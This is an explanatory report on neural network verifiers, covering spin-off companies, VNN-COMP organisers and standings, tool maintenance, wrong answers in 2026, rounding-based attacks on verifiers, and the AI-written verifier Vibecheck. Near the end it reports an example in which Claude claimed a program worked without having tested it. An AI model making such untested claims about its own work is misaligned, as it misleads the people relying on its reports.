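Mark Müller left academia. According to SRI Lab, Vechev's group at ETH Zurich, he led its research on guarantees for machine learning for two years. The lab says he is now chief technology officer of LogicStar AI, where he works on software agents that fix bugs. LogicStar's *Mark Müller* page says he had collaborated with Porsche, Mercedes, Airbus and the Swiss railway company SBB. That experience may have made working at a company attractive to him, but he has not given this as a reason.

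### Companies with roots in the groups

LogicStar's other founders also came from program analysis. INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, lists Boris Paskalev as chief executive and Veselin Raychev as chief architect. Both held senior posts at DeepCode, a company that analysed source code and is now part of the security firm Snyk. Vechev advises LogicStar. The company calls itself a spin-off from INSAIT, so its link to ETH is indirect. It helps customers maintain ordinary software and doesn't sell a neural network verifier.

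Lomuscio founded Safe Intelligence, which stayed closer to verification and offers tools and model checks to companies in finance, transport, robotics and aviation. It raised £4.15 million in 2025 from investors led by Amadeus Capital Partners, according to a company profile published with a conference talk, Cichra's *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF* (2026).

The company's H²V method tests whether a classifier's answer changes when someone rotates, scales or shifts an image. A few numbers, such as an angle and a scale, describe these changes, even though they can alter every pixel. H²V uses a space-filling curve, a single line that winds through all combinations of these numbers, so the search has only one quantity to vary. But a short move along the line can cause a larger change in the image. With two numbers, the largest possible change grows with the square root of the distance along the line, so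 moving a quarter as far only halves it. This kind of limit, called a Hölder condition, lets the search rule out stretches of the line between tested points, much as DeepGO does with straight slopes.

The company reports using H²V on image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, but the proof holds only under certain conditions. As with DeepGO, these probably include a valid limit on how fast the output can change. This work is closer to Oxford's search than to Venus or VeriNet, even though the company's founder came from Imperial.

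Some researchers work for a company and stay on a university or public team. In 2021, one member of the Marabou team was at Amazon Web Services and another was at NRI Secure, a Japanese security company. Julien Lehmann worked on PyRAT at CEA List in 2025 and was still on the team in 2026, after moving to the French software company OCamlPro.

### Who runs the competition

Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon and Taylor Johnson chaired VNN-COMP in 2020. Eight teams took part, and the competition did not rank their tools. The developers of ReluVal, Neurify and auto_LiRPA had expressed interest that year, but none of those tools competed. In 2021 their developers jointly entered alpha-beta-CROWN and won.

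Only two of the eight tools from 2020, NNV and nnenum, were in the 2026 competition. The organisers have changed more slowly than the entrants. Johnson has been involved every year, and Bak has co-written every annual report since 2021. Liu did not co-write the reports from 2024 onward, though VNN-COMP lists her with Johnson and several newer organisers for a tutorial in Singapore in January 2026.

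The 2026 report has nine authors, including Ladner, whose TUM dissertation is also dated 2026. Six of the nine were on competing teams, as all three organisers had been in 2021. This is a conflict of interest, but the organisers publish the results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the ranking. None of the nine came from Illinois, whose team won.

The competition's funders have changed too. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab paid for the teams' test runs in 2022, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) also acknowledges a gift from the Lu Jin Family Foundation. In 2026, two companies that didn't enter a tool, Safe Intelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing.

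## Which tools are maintained and whether their results can be reproduced

VNN-COMP is the best yearly record of which tools still work. Eight tools took part in 2020, twelve in 2021, eleven in 2022 and seven in 2023, and Brix and colleagues list eight for 2024. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven in 2025, after an eighth team withdrew during the evaluation. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools from eleven teams for 2026, because Vanderbilt and Stony Brook each entered two.

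### Entries, places and licences

The table gives the 2026 standings in the regular track, which contains the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for.

| Tool | First entry | 2025 place | 2026 place | 2026 score | Commercial software needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 2021 | 1 | 1 | 2344.0 | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| Vibecheck | 2026 | – | 2 | 2278.6 | Gurobi |
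| PyRAT | 2023 | 3 | 3 | 1813.6 | None, but PyRAT itself is closed-source |
| NeuralSAT | 2023 | 2 | 4 | 1725.5 | Gurobi |
| NNV | 2020 | 5 | 5 | 1149.5 | MATLAB |
| CORA | 2024 | 4 | 6 | 1055.5 | MATLAB |
| Bright | 2026 | – | 7 | 1000.5 | Gurobi |
| n2v | 2026 | – | 8 | 984.5 | None |
| SuperSimple | 2026 | – | 9 | 665.3 | None |
| ACT | 2026 | – | 10 | 650.3 | Gurobi, optional |
| nnenum | 2020 | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | Gurobi, optional |
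| SobolBox | 2025 | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | None |
| Agate | 2026 | – | 13 | 0 | None |

The organisers' summary lists no outside licence for vibecheck or Bright, but the developers of both tools list Gurobi. Reproducing the results of six of these tools may therefore require a Gurobi or MATLAB licence.

Scores from different years are not comparable. The organisers scale the scores on each benchmark relative to the best tool, so a verifier that solves the same problems every year loses points whenever a rival improves. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks to track progress from year to year.

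### Absent tools and unchanged ones

ERAN and Oxford's OVAL verifier last entered the competition in 2021, VeriNet and MN-BaB in 2022, and Marabou and NeVer2 in 2024. These tools may still be maintained. Marabou, for example, gained its method for reusing conflicts after its last entry. The auto_LiRPA library has never competed under its own name, but alpha-beta-CROWN and SuperSimple both depend on it.

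Entering also takes work that doesn't help a tool's ordinary users. Each team must write scripts that install the tool automatically, obtain any licences and run every problem in a fixed format. A group whose users want something else, such as to check properties of several networks in one Python program, may have better uses for its time.

A competition entry also does not prove that a tool has changed. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same commit, or exact version of the code, for NeuralSAT. If that is accurate, NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth without any change to the program. Its developers were still active, since they cite several of their own papers from 2026, but they may have focused on new research and left the competition version alone.

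### How tools decay

Research code often depends on one student. The 2025 competition version of nnenum was in the GitHub account of Ali Arjomandbigdeli, a student at Stony Brook. His description mentions DeepPoly-style bounds, which the team had added over several years. The 2026 version is in Doug Wehbe's account and uses less memory for convolutional layers. The team does not say whether it includes all the earlier additions, so new users have to work out which copy to use.

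CORA's competition version moved from one team member's account to another's between 2025 and 2026. Separate competition copies, such as those from the CORA and alpha-beta-CROWN teams, preserve the code the organisers ran, but they can miss later corrections. A tool's main version may no longer give the same results as its competition copy.

Since 2025, teams have also been able to publish a short reviewed paper about their entry. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) lists a deadline of 15 May for these papers and 30 June for the final scripts, so a paper may describe an older version of the tool than the one that competed.

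A verifier may need particular versions of PyTorch, a solver and a graphics driver, and an update to any of them can stop it from running. Toby Murray had to make minor repairs to ELINA's build files before he could test GPUPoly.

David Shriver built DNNF to search for counterexamples to many kinds of property using ordinary adversarial attacks. The last recorded change to its public code was in August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. Four years later Shriver entered a successor, Agate, which uses a similar transformation. Agate merges the network and the negated property into one model, and a solver then looks for an input that satisfies the model. DNNF produced a separate model for each part of a complicated property, whereas Agate combines them all.

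### One format for many verifiers

Shriver also built DNNV, a framework that lets users write a network and a property once and run several verifiers on them. This removes much of the work of converting files. But any verifier that DNNV supports can change its interface, so someone has to keep DNNV compatible with all of them. Ecosyste.ms' *dnnv* counts eight code contributors, only one of whom has an academic email address.

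Changliu Liu and her colleagues reimplemented many groups' methods in a single language, Julia, in NeuralVerification.jl, which accompanies their 2019 survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. ModelVerification.jl is a later toolbox from Liu's group. Putting the methods in one library makes them easier to study and compare, but a slow Julia version is weak evidence that the original program is slow.

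Shared formats have probably helped more, because they divide the work among the developers. But the first version of VNN-LIB had no precise syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and parsers for several programming languages. These additions came late, which fits a complaint by Cordeiro and colleagues, many of whom build verifiers, that the field put algorithms and tools first and neglected support for programming languages.

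In 2026 the organisers also published their evaluation platform. A team can now install it on its own server and run its tool in a Docker container, an isolated software environment, using the competition's procedure. The time limits for all 30 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours, so checking one tool's complete results takes at most about six days on one suitable machine. Most research groups can do this, although they still need the licences and, for most tools, a GPU.

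Matthias König and his colleagues ran many verifiers side by side on image classifiers and found no single best one, so a user could reproduce a result perfectly and still not know which verifier to choose. They used default settings, so their results may be closer to what an ordinary user would get than competition results obtained with settings chosen by the developers.

### Wrong answers in 2026

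A false proof can lead users to deploy an unsafe network, while a timeout only wastes their time. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers in the regular track together with missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Wrong answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, with 661 in safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three others 4 |
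| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The competition report explains only Agate's result. Shriver says that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and that he has since fixed it. The numbers largely support his explanation. In safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, alpha-beta-CROWN found 662 violations and Agate had 661 wrong answers. In a benchmark on aircraft maintenance, both numbers were 17.

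But the bug may not explain everything. In a benchmark on power grids, Agate gave 15 wrong answers, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, so at least eight of Agate's wrong answers must be on properties that alpha-beta-CROWN proved.

### A stricter check of counterexamples

In 2026, the organisers changed how they check counterexamples. Verifiers and networks both round their numbers, so earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to miss the property's limits slightly. But this tolerance changes the property being checked. In the example network, "y is at most 2" is true when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. If x1 may be 1.00005, y can reach 2.0001. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

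Now the input must lie exactly within the region. The organisers run it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and compare the output with the property:

- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output falls short by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but tools that claimed a proof keep theirs.
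- Otherwise the answer is wrong and costs 150 points.

Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both earn full points. Suppose the property is "y is below 2.00005", which is true. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, which is 0.00005 short of a violation, so the organisers would accept either this input as a counterexample or a proof that the property holds. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Fixing the software version makes the answer repeatable, but a different program could still round a borderline case the other way.

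The stricter rule could explain many of the wrong answers from NeuralSAT and nnenum. In safeNLP, NeuralSAT found 573 valid counterexamples and gave 86 wrong answers, a total of 659, just under the 662 known violations. It may have found real violations but written out inputs that rounding had pushed slightly outside the allowed region. The old rule would have accepted those inputs, and NeuralSAT's code apparently hadn't changed. But the totals would also fit 86 false proofs, and the published tables do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

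NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points in safeNLP for correct answers but lost 12,900 for those 86 answers, which reduced its score there to zero. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have gained about 89 points in the final standings and finished just ahead of PyRAT.

### Attacks on the verifier

Attackers can also exploit rounding errors. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed that an attacker can find images that a network misclassifies even though a verifier has proved the network robust around them. Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed networks that caused rounding errors inside the verifier, so that it missed behaviour hidden in the networks.

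Checking counterexamples more strictly does not protect against this, because someone still has to find the counterexample. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) therefore starts from the network's actual program, written in C with floating-point numbers. It presents 912 test cases, from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and uses them to evaluate eight verifiers made for ordinary software. This brings the proof much closer to what a computer will run, but the largest of these networks is far smaller than an image classifier such as VGG16.

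### Hidden counterexamples

Most benchmarks can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, from the alpha-beta-CROWN team, addresses this by deliberately including counterexamples that ordinary gradient attacks are unlikely to find. The 2026 version has 60 problems on two simple image networks.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
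| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples but also gave no false results, as a sound verifier should when it cannot decide. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved the most problems but lost first place on its own team's benchmark because of its one wrong answer. The report does not specify the cause of that error, or whether NeuralSAT's eight mistakes were false proofs or invalid counterexamples.

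False proofs can go unnoticed in benchmarks without planted counterexamples. In a benchmark on vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT's result may be a real advance, but it did much worse than alpha-beta-CROWN on other image networks, with 35 proofs against 127 on CIFAR-100. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed problems for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT still received the full 100 points, though the tools would have ranked in the same order without them.

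SobolBox is a clearer example of why an empty row in the table of wrong answers is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Its "holds" answers rest only on samples, yet the organisers counted 204 of them as correct. In the image-generation benchmark, they credited SobolBox with nine proofs, while no other tool had more than eight.

### SuperSimple

Konstantin Kaulen's SuperSimple first runs a gradient attack. If that finds no counterexample, it runs CROWN and then CROWN with optimised slopes. If neither proves the property, it returns "unknown". It never splits a problem into cases, but it scored 665.3, while nnenum, which can in principle settle any ReLU problem, scored 489.3. Both ran on machines without a GPU.

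SuperSimple would still have led nnenum, by about 730 to 617, if both tools had answered "unknown" wherever they were wrong. Its lead came partly from supporting more kinds of network and partly from its attack. In the benchmark proposed by CORA's developers, both tools proved 21 properties, but SuperSimple found 126 counterexamples and nnenum found one. But nnenum did far better on problems with few inputs, which suit star sets. It solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, compared with 92 for SuperSimple.

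nnenum's developers might therefore gain more from adding a standard attack than from refining star sets again. Kaulen also wants to use SuperSimple to find benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved 149 of 150 problems in a malware benchmark, so that benchmark can hardly separate the leading tools any more. It proved no properties on CIFAR-100, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the images that CROWN could verify.

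### Vibecheck

Maintenance is a harder question for Vibecheck, which Bak and Wehbe created in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, compared with 3,164 for alpha-beta-CROWN, and got the top score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of its deficit came from one benchmark on traffic signs, where it found 22 counterexamples and alpha-beta-CROWN found 36. The table of wrong answers does not list Vibecheck.

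People did not write vibecheck's code, but its 1,161 counterexamples can be trusted anyway, because the organisers checked each one by running the network. Its 1,947 proofs depend on the code being correct. No other tool found a valid counterexample to any of the properties it proved, which include all 50 true properties in SAT ReLU, where the right answers are known in advance. On most benchmarks alpha-beta-CROWN proved a similar number of properties, so it has probably confirmed most of vibecheck's results. However, both tools use much the same bounds and could share a mistake about rounding.

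Tests like these can still miss a bug in an operation that the benchmarks rarely use. Vojdani (2026) points out in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* that testing cannot show the absence of bugs, and gives an example involving the same model. He asked Claude to build and validate a demonstration. The demonstration gave unexpected output, and Claude acknowledged that it had not tested its claim that the program worked. People also make untested claims about their code, but a developer who wrote the code usually remembers why a bound is valid, whereas the developers of a program like vibecheck may have to work this out from code they have never read closely.

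The conditions were also unusually good for writing a verifier this way. The methods were already published, often with open code, and years of benchmarks and results from other tools were available for testing. Even the competition's new benchmarks were due more than seven weeks before the final scripts. A team without Bak's experience, working on a problem with no existing tools to compare against, might not notice when its program was wrong.

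Vibecheck weakens one argument for maintaining a verifier over the long term, which is that a competitive one takes years to program. It doesn't show that maintenance is unnecessary, because nobody has yet had to keep vibecheck working for years. Code that takes less work to write could make upkeep easier, or it could leave users with more short-lived tools to choose from. Bak published his own account of the project in July 2026, and the code is on GitHub.

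If vibecheck produced certificates for an independent checker, users could rely on its proofs without reading its code. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for all entrants, and such certificates would matter just as much for verifiers written by hand.
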